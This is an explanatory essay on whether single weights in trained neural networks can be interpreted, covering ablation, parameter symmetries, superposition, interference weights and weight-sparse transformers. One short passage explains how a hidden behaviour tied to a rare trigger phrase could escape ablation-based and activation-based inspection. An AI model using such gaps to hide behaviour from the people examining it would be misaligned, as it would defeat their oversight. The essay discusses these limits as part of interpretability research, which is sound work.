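# Can the individual weights of a trained neural network be interpreted without first choosing a behaviour to explain?

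## Weights and three ways of explaining them

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training starts them at random values and then adjusts all of them slightly, many thousands of times, so that the network's outputs fit the training data better. Nobody chooses the final values or records what any one of them is for. Even the small language model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes has 67 million weights.

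Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithms a neural network's weights implement. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) compared the weights to the instructions of a compiled computer program and were surprised that researchers seldom look at them directly. In most work in the field, researchers start with something the model does and then search for the parts responsible. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) instead asked whether a single weight, taken alone, can have an explanation that holds over all the text a model trained on.

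### Where the weights sit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and produces, at each position, a probability for every token that might come next. Its first set of weights, the embedding, holds one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. That list starts off the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps and updates for each position in the text. Each coordinate of this vector is called a channel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a means of communication between layers that does no processing itself. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, and writes to it by adding a result. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final state of the stream into a score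 for each possible next token.

Between the embedding and the unembedding, two kinds of layer alternate. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from one position in the text to another. A head's query and key weight matrices determine how much each position draws on itself and earlier positions. Its value and output weight matrices determine what the head copies and which channels it copies to.

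The other kind of layer is the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, which works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons. Neuron *j* multiplies each channel *x*ᵢ by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function φ:

*a*ⱼ = φ( Σᵢ W_in[*i*, *j*] · *x*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ )

Here *b*ⱼ is another learned number, and φ typically leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and maps negative ones to near zero. The result *a*ⱼ is the neuron's activation. A second matrix then adds some multiple of *a*ⱼ to each channel of the stream. Activations vary with the input, whereas weights are fixed after training.

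The weight W_in[*i*, *j*] multiplies the value of channel *i* by the same number in every context as it enters neuron *j*. For this reason, the research note *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes weights as the "most natural global components" of a network. But this arithmetic doesn't show what channel *i* carries or what happens when neuron *j* becomes active. An instruction in a compiled program that adds one register to another means little until somebody works out what the registers hold, and Voss and colleagues argue that weights need the same kind of context.

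Supplying the context is hard because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one reason networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features have to share dimensions. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's workings as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are small auxiliary networks trained to separate overlapping features in a model's activations.

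### Switching a part off

The basic experiment is ablation, in which researchers switch off part of the model and see what changes. They usually switch off a single weight by setting it to zero. For a neuron or channel, they often substitute its average value instead, because its value may rarely be zero in normal use.

Researchers commonly measure the change with either the loss or the KL divergence. The loss (in full, cross-entropy loss) is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a body of text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 has a loss of about 0.69 nats at that position. The KL divergence compares the model's predictions before and after the ablation, regardless of which token actually came next. If *p* is the original probability of a token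 and *q* its probability after the ablation, the divergence is the sum of *p* · ln(*p*/*q*) over all tokens in the vocabulary.

Suppose a model gives equal probability to a digit and a closing bracket as the next token, and removing a weight shifts the probabilities to 60% for the digit and 40% for the bracket. The KL divergence between the original and new predictions is 0.02 nats whichever token comes next, but the loss falls by 0.18 nats if it is the digit and rises by 0.22 if it is the bracket. So a weight can visibly affect the predictions yet, on average, leave their accuracy unchanged or make it worse. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls the size of a weight's influence on the outputs its "effectiveness" and its influence on the loss its "helpfulness".

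### One weight, three explanations

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that is active mainly on numbers. It is in a model of Python code that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained so that about 99% of its weights are exactly zero. Nine nonzero weights feed the neuron. What would it mean to explain one of these weights, *w*?

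A behaviour-first explanation begins with a chosen task, such as deciding whether a number in a line of code continues for another digit. Sharkey and colleagues set out the usual steps. The researcher collects examples of the task and treats the network as a graph, with parts as nodes and connections as edges. The researcher then intervenes on the nodes and edges to find the subset that matters for the task, called the circuit. Next, the researcher proposes a role for each part, tests the proposal, and finally checks whether the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, includes anything unnecessary or leaves out anything important. In most such work the nodes are whole attention heads and MLP layers, so the explanation doesn't cover a single weight such as *w*. Gao and colleagues use a finer graph, in which each edge is one nonzero weight. Their method shows whether *w* is in the circuit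 for the task, and if it is, the explanation describes what *w* contributes there.

A per-component explanation applies to the pieces that add up to *w*, rather than to *w* itself. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a network's parameters form one long vector with no obvious division into parts, so their method learns a division. It splits each weight matrix into a sum of simple matrices, each the product of a column and a row, plus a remainder that makes the total exact. Training pushes these pieces towards a state in which the model needs only a few of them on any given input and the rest can be removed, in any combination, without disturbing the output. If *w* is 0.8, for example, it might be the sum of 0.5 from a piece that deals with numbers in general, 0.4 from one that deals with dates and −0.1 from a third (the figures are invented).

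The per-weight explanation keeps *w* as training left it and describes its effect across all inputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim run the model over a large sample of text, once unchanged and once with *w* set to zero, find the positions where the predictions differ, and look for a short description that covers those positions and few others. For the digit neuron, the descriptions differ from weight to weight, several of them according to how many digits the number has. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim prefer raw weights partly because the pieces of a learned division may belong to the procedure that produced them rather than to the model. However, a raw weight is not guaranteed to do only one describable thing.

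### Why not start from a behaviour?

One reason is that the same part can serve many behaviours. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) studied two different tasks in GPT-2 Medium whose circuits share 78% of their attention heads, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026). This reuse might only mean that the two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks, some of them quite unrelated, in five models. When the parts were whole heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit did. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another.

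For circuits made of individual neurons, the gap grew to between 27 and 29 points, so these circuits were specific to their tasks. But the neurons in them varied between examples of the same task. Neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. Li and Subramani did not test single weights, which may behave differently. Still, the result makes it doubtful that tasks are a natural way to classify something as small as *w*.

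Studying one task also reveals only some of what a part of the network does. Gao and colleagues traced how their sparse model closes a string in Python with the right kind of quotation mark. The circuit runs through two neurons and two attention channels. These four parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and closing strings uses nine of them. The other 32 may matter on other inputs or hardly at all, and studying how the model closes strings can't establish which. This is also a favourable case, since the six channels in their circuit for counting nested brackets have 283 connections.

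Some weights belong to no circuit that anyone has named. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks by hand, which is a lot for the field but very few compared with what even a small model does. Researchers have tended to pick tasks that are easy to define and study, which Sharkey and colleagues call "streetlight interpretability". This matters most when nobody suspects the behaviour of interest. *Weight Oracles* (2026) argues that activation-based methods in general have this problem, because they cannot detect a hidden behaviour unless the investigator knows which inputs to try.

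That complaint still partly applies to per-weight explanation, which needs no list of tasks but, if it relies on ablation, needs text to run the model on. A weight that matters only after some rare trigger phrase will appear to have no effect in any sample that lacks the phrase.

### What a fixed behaviour buys

The case for starting from a behaviour is strong and mostly practical. The question is precise. In the string-closing task, the model has two possible answers, and the examples differ only in which quotation mark opened the string. It also takes little data. Li and Subramani extracted each circuit from 1,000 examples and tested it on 200 more. Assessing connections over everything a model does takes far more data. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* studies virtual weights, the direct effects of one unit on another that come from multiplying the matrices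 between them. Estimating their influence on the outputs of a one-layer model took about 537 million tokens, and measuring whether a random sample of them helped or harmed took a billion. A single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so measuring its net effect takes many tokens.

Most importantly, researchers can check whether an explanation succeeds. Gao and colleagues froze every part of the model outside a circuit at its average value and confirmed that the model could still do the task. When they ablated only the circuit, performance collapsed. They also used their account of a circuit to predict mistakes, which would be hard to do from a catalogue of individual weights. The bracket-counting circuit averages a signal over the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list as if it were flat. The model made this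 mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models (ordinary ones, with nearly all their weights nonzero).

These checks have limits. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit can match a model's average performance on a task while describing individual examples badly. The choice of method also matters a good deal. In Li and Subramani's comparison, the circuits of heads and layers that two methods found for the same task were less alike than those that one of the methods found for different tasks. So passing a test on a task does not show that a circuit is unique or specific to that task. It does show something definite, which most claims about a model as a whole do not.

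### What "interpreting a weight" can mean

Much of the disagreement over whether weights are interpretable comes from using one word for three achievements.

The most modest of the three explanations is knowing when a weight matters, which means having a rule that picks out the inputs on which removing *w* changes the predictions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test for this, and they say explicitly that it falls short of knowing what the weight computes once it is active. In the digit neuron, for example, one weight might push the activation up on two-digit numbers and another might push it down on the same numbers, yet the same rule could describe when each of them matters.

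Understanding what a weight computes requires knowing something about what it connects at both ends, as well as its sign and size. Sharkey and colleagues note that a description of part of a network can cover what activates it or what its activation causes, and should preferably cover both. The string-closing circuit comes close to having such descriptions. One neuron is active on either kind of opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. These descriptions make it possible to interpret each of the circuit's nine weights, at least while the model is closing strings.

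The third achievement is predicting, before running the altered model, what will happen when somebody deletes the weight, doubles it or reverses its sign. Knowing what the weight computes does not guarantee this, because other parts of a network sometimes take over when one part is gone, which Sharkey and colleagues discuss as "backup" behaviour, and a weight with a known function in one task may have unknown functions elsewhere. Li and Subramani point to earlier evidence that finding where a model stores a fact does not straightforwardly show where to edit the model to change that fact.

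Prediction also does not always require understanding. A table of measured ablation effects can predict the result of repeating the same ablation without explaining it. Since φ is nonlinear, the table is also a poor guide to what doubling *w* would do. A useful prediction has to cover changes that have not been tried. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as a practical reason for studying parameters, because an account of a model in terms of its activations makes it hard to know which parameters to edit to get a particular change in behaviour.

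## When a single weight can have a meaning of its own: mathematical arguments and toy models

Many different settings of a network's weights compute exactly the same function. If the weight from channel 2 to some neuron is 1 in one such setting and −0.2 in another, an explanation of why it is 1 is partly an explanation of a choice of coordinates. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) propose the rule that a quantity belongs to the parameterisation and not to the model if rewriting the weights changes the quantity but not the function. They wrote the rule for activations, but it applies at least as directly to raw weights.

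### Rewriting the weights without changing the function

Take an MLP with two channels, two neurons and one output. Its nonlinearity is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

*a*₁ = ReLU(2*x*₁ − *x*₂),  *a*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂),  *y* = 3*a*₁ − *a*₂

If the channels hold (2, 1), both activations are 3 and the output is 6.

Swapping the two neurons, along with all the weights into and out of them, does not change what the network computes. The weight 2 moves to another place in the matrix, but it still connects channel 1 to the neuron that computes 2*x*₁ − *x*₂, so any explanation of the weight still applies.

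Rescaling makes a little more of a weight's value arbitrary. If we multiply the weights into the first neuron by 10 and divide the weight out of it by 10, its activation becomes 30, and it still contributes 0.3 × 30 = 9 to the output. So the absolute size of a weight into a ReLU neuron can't be interpreted without looking at the weights out of that neuron. Rescaling does preserve the weight's sign and its size relative to the other weights into the same neuron. In a gated MLP, even some signs are arbitrary. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to one weighted sum and multiplies the result by a second weighted sum, so the output stays the same if we flip the signs of all the weights in the second sum and all the neuron's outgoing weights.

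For plain ReLU networks, reordering neurons and positive rescaling are often the only ways to change the weights without changing the function. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two units in its input and in each hidden layer has a region of weight settings where the function determines all the weights, up to those two changes. It also constructs regions where other continuous changes preserve the function, although no neuron is superfluous. Such changes are easier to picture when two neurons switch on at exactly the same boundary, a case that the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) sets aside as degenerate. If both neurons compute the same sum, outgoing weights of 1 and 2 have the same effect as 0 and 3.

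The residual stream allows much more freedom, because every layer reads it and writes to it through plain matrix multiplication. Describe the two channels in rotated coordinates:

*x*₁′ = 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂,  *x*₂′ = −0.8*x*₁ + 0.6*x*₂

The input (2, 1) becomes (2, −1). To compensate, apply the same rotation to the weights into each neuron:

| Weight from | To neuron 1, before | To neuron 1, after | To neuron 2, before | To neuron 2, after |
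|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Channel 2 | −1 | −2.2 | 1 | −0.2 |

Neuron 1 now receives 0.4 × 2 + 2.2 × 1 = 3 and neuron 2 receives 1.4 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 3, as before. Yet all four weights are different, and one has changed sign. The same rotation can also make a zero weight nonzero, since it turns the pair (5, 0) into (3, −4).

Rotating the residual stream of a full transformer requires rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it (Elhage et al., 2021). In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tried this on a trained model with 200 million parameters, in which they had replaced the usual normalisation with a version that treats all directions alike. The model's loss was about 3.02 nats. Random rotations raised it on average, but by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random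 seeds.

Attention heads add a further freedom of their own. The score that decides how much one position draws on another is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, so it depends on the two weight matrices only through the product *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K. Here is a head with two internal dimensions (the rows, separated by semicolons) reading two channels (the columns):

*W*_Q = [1 2; 0 1],  *W*_K = [3 0; 1 1],  *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K = [3 0; 7 1]

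We can multiply *W*_Q on the left by the invertible matrix [2 1; 1 1], and *W*_K on the left by the transpose of that matrix's inverse, [1 −1; −1 2]. This gives [2 5; 1 3] and [2 −1; −1 2]. All eight entries have changed and both zeros are gone, but the product is still [3 0; 7 1], so the head behaves identically.

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which is common in current models, removes most of this freedom. It groups a head's dimensions into pairs and rotates each pair of query and key coordinates by an angle that grows with the token's position. This places a rotation between *W*_Q and *W*_K that depends on the distance between the two tokens. A matrix can move from *W*_Q to *W*_K only if it commutes with that rotation at every distance. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that this leaves only a rotation and a change of scale within each pair.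 The matrix [2 1; 1 1] is not of that form, so the rewriting above would change the scores of a RoPE head. For a head with 64 dimensions, the freedom falls from 4,096 adjustable numbers to 64, two for each of the 32 pairs. But a rotation within a pair still mixes two rows of *W*_Q, so even with RoPE the function does not determine any single query weight. RoPE does not affect the value and output weights, and any invertible matrix can still move between those.

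Some products of weights do stay the same under every change of coordinates in the stream. Suppose an earlier neuron writes (1, 1) to the two channels. Its direct effect on neuron 1 is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1. In the rotated coordinates it writes (1.4, −0.2), and the effect is 0.4 × 1.4 + 2.2 × 0.2, which is also 1. This effect is a virtual weight, and it has a definite value because it connects two neurons rather than a neuron and a channel.

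### What fixes the coordinates

The function a network computes may not determine the value of a given weight, but that doesn't necessarily mean training left the weight in random coordinates. If the architecture or the training favours one set of coordinates, a single weight in those coordinates can still carry information, both about what the model computes and about how it came to be.

The coordinates of MLP neurons are the most firmly fixed, because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Suppose the sums entering two neurons are (3, −1). ReLU gives (3, 0), which the rotation used above turns into (1.8, −2.4). Rotating first gives (1, −3), which ReLU turns into (1, 0). The results differ, so one cannot rotate the neurons and compensate by changing the neighbouring weights. *GaugeQuant* (2026) gives the same argument for the smoother function SiLU and for the multiplication inside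 a gated MLP. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call coordinates that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. They regard a privileged basis as necessary for asking whether a coordinate is interpretable, but not as a guarantee that it will be.

Normalisation only slightly limits how the stream can be rotated. Many transformers apply LayerNorm before a layer reads the stream. It subtracts the average over all channels, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies each channel by its own learned number. But one can merge the learned numbers into the next weight matrix, and the subtraction singles out only the direction along which all channels are equal. Many rotations therefore still leave the network's output unchanged, provided the weights are adjusted to match.

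The choice of optimiser seems to matter more. Plain gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the gradient, so if one rotates the coordinates, the path of training rotates with them. Adam, the standard optimiser for language models for many years, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so the direction of its step depends on the coordinates. On the first step, for example, all nonzero updates are about equally large. If the gradient is (1, 0), Adam moves along (1, 0). If the coordinates are rotated so that the same gradient becomes (0.6, −0.8), Adam moves along (1, −1), which is (1.4, 0.2) in the original coordinates.

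There is good evidence that this affects trained models. In the stream of the 200-million-parameter model, Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 channels, out of 1,280, that sometimes took extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, the values across channels should follow a bell curve, whose kurtosis (a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are) is 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. It stayed high when they removed LayerNorm's dependence on particular coordinates, so by elimination they suspected Adam. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, then trained the same 12-million-parameter model twice. The kurtosis ended more than 100 above the bell-curve value with Adam, but stayed at about that value throughout training with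 gradient descent plus momentum. The second run needed roughly 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Something similar happens inside attention heads. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair started out computing the same function, but Singh had rotated each head's query and key weights together in one of them. Under gradient descent, the models stayed equivalent up to rounding error. Under Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training their products *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K differed by 56% relative to the size of the matrices. Under Muon, a newer optimiser whose updates rotate along with the weights, they diverged no more than copies that differed only by tiny random noise. If that holds at larger scale, there is less reason to expect individual query and key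 weights to mean anything in a model trained with Muon than in one trained with Adam.

None of this shows that Adam's preferred coordinates are meaningful. High kurtosis indicates that some channels are unusual, but those channels may carry nothing that anyone could describe. Elhage and colleagues also trained a model with a different fixed rotation at every point where a layer reads or writes. Its heavy tails nearly vanished and it learned just as well, so the alignment with channels looks like a side effect of training.

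A more deliberate way to fix the coordinates is to penalise or limit nonzero weights. Ordinary weight decay cannot fix them, because it penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 25 for both (5, 0) and (3, −4). The sum of absolute values, however, is 5 for the first and 7 for the second, and the number of nonzero weights is one and two. A training procedure that penalises either of these quantities will favour (5, 0). Yao and colleagues note that in dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, a penalty of this kind on the learned features leaves only the order and signs of those features undetermined. Gao and colleagues limit the number of nonzero weights in the model itself. This picks out the coordinates with the fewest connections, and one may hope that the connections are also easiest to describe in those coordinates.

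### Superposition of features and of weights

Even in well-fixed coordinates, one weight may serve several unrelated purposes. Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When five features had to fit into two dimensions and were often active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions.

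A regular pentagon is one arrangement of this kind. Five arrows of length 1 point to its corners, one for each feature. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, then reading the stored vector along each arrow gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. A bias of −0.31 followed by a ReLU removes the four false readings and reduces the true one to 0.69, which longer arrows can make up for. Errors can occur when several features are active together. If the first and third are both active, for example, the second gets 0.31 from each, and the bias cancels only one of them. If features are active rarely enough, the total error is still smaller than it would be if three of the five features were dropped.

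If the first arrow lies along the first dimension, the raw weights from the five features to that dimension are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so the dimension carries a mix of all five. A later weight applied to that dimension multiplies all five features at once. Its effect could be described feature by feature, but not in a single phrase unless the features had something in common.

The connections between features also get mixed together. Suppose two layers each hold more features than they have dimensions, and a researcher has identified all of the features. The virtual weight between any two features still depends on dimensions they share with other features, so unrelated features can have a sizeable connection. This mixing is called weight superposition, and the unwanted connections are called interference weights.

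### A toy model with known answers

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied such connections in the network from the 2022 paper:

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Olah and colleagues published it as an informal note and asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's preliminary experiments. The input *x* has 100 features, each active on 2% of inputs. The matrix *W* compresses them to 20 dimensions, and its transpose expands them again. They focused on the product *U* = *W*ᵀ*W*, whose entry *U*ᵢⱼ is the effective weight from feature *j* to output *i*. Since the network's task is to copy its input, the ideal *U* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

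With 20 dimensions the network cannot have that matrix, and a short calculation gives a lower bound on the typical size of the off-diagonal entries. A symmetric matrix that passes through 20 dimensions has at most 20 nonzero eigenvalues. If the diagonal entries are all 1, the eigenvalues sum to 100, so their squares sum to at least 20 × 5² = 500. The squared entries of *U* have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, and the diagonal contributes 100. The squares of the other 9,900 entries therefore sum to at least 400, so their root-mean-square size is at least about 0.2.

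The 2,000 raw weights in *W* are worse candidates for individual interpretation than the entries of *U*. Rotating the 20-dimensional space changes nearly every entry of *W* but leaves *U* unchanged. Changing a single raw weight alters a whole row and a whole column of *U*, or 199 effective weights. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* observes that, for virtual weights in general, no edit to the original parameters deletes just one virtual weight.

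To tell real connections from interference, Olah and colleagues trained a second network with a different random seed and plotted each entry of *U* in one network against the same entry in the other. The diagonal entries were clearly positive in both networks, and the other entries were unrelated between them. They had stopped training early because this gave a better match to patterns seen in a one-layer language model. When they trained for longer, the interference took on more structure but still differed between the two networks, while the real weights matched perfectly. So a match between independent training runs is a sign that a connection reflects the task. The test is easy here because feature 7 is the same feature in both networks, whereas researchers comparing two language models would first have to match up the features.

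### Two definitions of interference

Olah and colleagues give two definitions, and they can disagree. The first compares each weight with the value it would have in a model with room for every feature. Interference is the difference:

*U*ᵢⱼ = (ideal weight)ᵢⱼ + (interference)ᵢⱼ

The second uses the weight's helpfulness, which is the increase in loss Δ*L*(*U*ᵢⱼ) from setting *U*ᵢⱼ to zero. The weight is real if the loss rises appreciably, and interference if the loss stays the same or falls.

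A weight whose ideal value is 1 and whose actual value is 0.7 contains −0.3 of interference under the first definition. Under the second, the weight is real because the model does worse without it. The definitions conflict more sharply when two features always occur together and have unwanted connections of +0.3 and −0.3 to the same output. Both ideal values are zero, so both weights are pure interference under the first definition. But their effects cancel, so deleting either one alone could raise the loss, which would make that weight real under the second definition. The first definition splits a weight into parts, whereas the second sorts whole weights into two classes, and a weight's class depends on the data and the rest of the model.

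The second definition suits per-weight explanation better, because a researcher can apply it to a trained model without knowing the ideal weights. Both definitions require a lot of computation because they apply to every pair of features, and ten million features make a hundred trillion pairs.

A weight classed as interference is still an active connection in the network. One hypothesis is that such connections help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model go wrong. Olah and colleagues think alignment researchers can probably ignore most interference, but they add that this claim needs serious scrutiny. Relying on the claim seems risky, because a connection that is irrelevant on the training data may matter on unusual inputs.

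### When size does not tell them apart

In the copying network, one could find most of the real weights by looking for the big ones. A language model is rarely so tidy, so Olah and colleagues built a harder case. Instead of copying, the network had to imitate

*y* = ReLU(*Ax* + *v*)

where *A* is a random matrix with mostly zero entries and *v* is −0.1 throughout. They squeezed 128 features through 16 dimensions, with separate matrices for compressing and expanding. *A* consisted of eight blocks along the diagonal with about a tenth of the entries in each block nonzero, which comes to roughly 200 intended connections among 16,384 effective weights. In the trained network, real and interference weights overlapped in size.

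They had to search for settings that produced this. They wanted strong overlap, and two training runs that arranged the features differently but made some of the same choices about which connections to keep. They found such settings, but could not make these conditions last when training ran to convergence. The harder model therefore proves that size can fail as a guide, but doesn't show how often it does.

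They then tested four quick ways of picking out the real weights, counting a weight as real if removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. One was the weight's size. The others were its average effect on its target, a version of this that counts effects on strongly active targets more heavily, and how often the weight has any effect. Only the first can be calculated from the weights alone, while the rest require running the model on data. For each they plotted precision (the share of selected weights that are real) against recall (the share of real weights that the method selects). They soon decided that recall was the wrong measure, because it counts a trivial real weight the same as a vital one. When they replaced it with the summed loss benefit of the selected weights, the results looked "much more promising". However, that sum is based on removing weights one at a time, and removing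 many together could have a different effect.

### Sharing a weight is not always adding

Olah and colleagues suggest that a weight shared by several features sometimes behaves more like the maximum of the values those features need than like their sum. In their example, a model must double two features, *p* and *q*, that are never active together, using only one dimension. It can store *p* as a positive number and *q* as a negative one. A single weight of 2 then doubles both, and a ReLU on each side recovers 2*p* or 2*q*. Adding the weight of 2 that each feature needs would give 4, and both answers would be wrong.

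This is a difficulty for methods that assume additivity. Compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a long sparse list from a few measurements, requires the compression to be linear. Methods that split weights into learned pieces also require the pieces to add up to the original weights. A defender of such methods could fairly reply that the example above has only one piece, "double whatever is here", and that this piece is the right unit. That reply would also favour raw weights, since the single weight has a simpler description than the two virtual weights that pass through it. But the example is special because the two features point in exactly opposite directions. At other angles, as in the harder toy model, the sharing is only partial and the simple description no longer applies.

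### What a raw weight needs, and what toy models leave open

A raw weight can have a meaning of its own only if something fixes the coordinates at both of its ends. A weight from a channel to an MLP neuron is a fairly good candidate, because the nonlinearity fixes the neuron's coordinate and only the channel's is in doubt. Query, key, value and output weights are poorer candidates, because the coordinates at both ends depend on the optimiser or on a sparsity constraint. An embedding weight has one fixed coordinate, the token.

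The channel at each end of the weight also has to carry few enough features that a short description can cover them. Limiting the number of nonzero weights may help with this, as well as with lining features up with individual channels, because writing a feature across ten channels takes at least ten nonzero weights. The weight must also affect what the network does on the data, and its size may not show whether it does. If any of these conditions fails, a researcher can still measure the effect of setting the weight to zero, but may be unable to describe briefly when or why it occurs.

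All this is probably less clear-cut in a language model than in the toy models. The designers of the toy models chose the features in advance, and in the main experiments each feature was active independently of the others, whereas features of real text come in clusters. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that when features are correlated, their overlap can help a model to reconstruct them, so not all interference is noise. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) adds that an overlap matters only to the extent that the features occur together. Olah and colleagues saw a version of this when they trained a network on two sets of features that never appeared at the same time. Some weights between the sets were very large and negative. These weights could grow without doing harm because a ReLU outputs zero for negative input, and when one set was active,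 the other had no signal to suppress.

The toy models also have a single bottleneck and no attention-like mechanism. They mostly test whether features can share space, and do much less to test how many computations can. *Rotations in superposition* attempted the second kind of test, using hand-coded MLP weights to run many small circuits at once. A reply under the post concedes that, at sizes that fit on a laptop, the construction worked only where there was little room for superposition. Because its weights were hand-coded, the construction can show what a network could do but not what training produces.

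Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their toy networks. Since then, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has identified interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. But those weights connect tokens, learned features and outputs. The toy models also give no estimate of how many raw weights in a language model meet the conditions above.

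## Training models whose weights are mostly zero

One can train a model under constraints that make its weights more likely to be interpretable, rather than looking for interpretable weights in an ordinary model. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing nearly all the weights of a small transformer to be exactly zero.

### How the training works

The model resembles GPT-2, usually with eight layers and 2,048 channels, and learns to predict Python code. Each training step first updates every weight with AdamW (a common version of Adam), then keeps the entries of each matrix that are largest in absolute value and sets the rest to zero. If an update leaves (0.9, −0.7, 0.3, 0.1) and the limit is two nonzero entries, the result is (0.9, −0.7, 0, 0). The zeroed entries still receive gradients, so one of them can return if the next update makes it larger in absolute value than an entry that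 was kept.

Training starts with a dense model. The number of weights allowed to be nonzero then falls steadily, over the first half of training in most runs and over the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 ends up nonzero. The limit also applies to embeddings and biases, and all matrices have the same fraction of nonzero entries.

The model also zeroes about three-quarters of the values that pass between its parts, again keeping the largest, and does so separately for a head's queries, keys and values. This helps fix the coordinates inside a head, because most rewritings of the query and key weights would now change which values are kept, and so change the output. The attention channels may therefore be readable partly because the activations are sparse, and not only because the weights are. Gao and colleagues found that moderate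 activation sparsity helped on top of weight sparsity, while too much worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size.

One part of the model is deliberately dense. It is a table with a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary, and it adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. Each of the table's roughly four million entries is a raw weight with an obvious meaning, because its row and column correspond to known tokens. The table also means that the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens tend to follow which.

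The training procedure keeps at least four nonzero weights in every neuron and attention channel, so that fewer neurons stop working during training. Gao and colleagues suspect that this rule also preserves some irrelevant neurons, and they are unsure whether they would use it again. Some of the nonzero weights in such a model therefore probably have no function to explain.

### Finding the circuit for a task

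In each of the 20 tasks, the model chooses between two continuations. In one task, it must work out from a file's name whether the program should open the file for reading or writing. In another, it must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds to each differently.

To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues attach a switch to every node, meaning every neuron, every attention channel and every point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. When a switch is off, the node stays at its average value over the training data. Each switch depends on a learned number and is on when that number is positive. An on-off switch gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the method substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when it computes gradients. It then minimises

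task loss + *λ* × (number of nodes switched on)

where *λ* sets how heavily extra nodes count. The same switches apply to every example and every position in the text. Finally, the method adjusts the number of nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. Gao and colleagues tuned the settings of this search separately for each model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time.

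At any given task loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary text. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed made it more capable and its circuits smaller. Training on more text also made the model more capable but generally enlarged its circuits.

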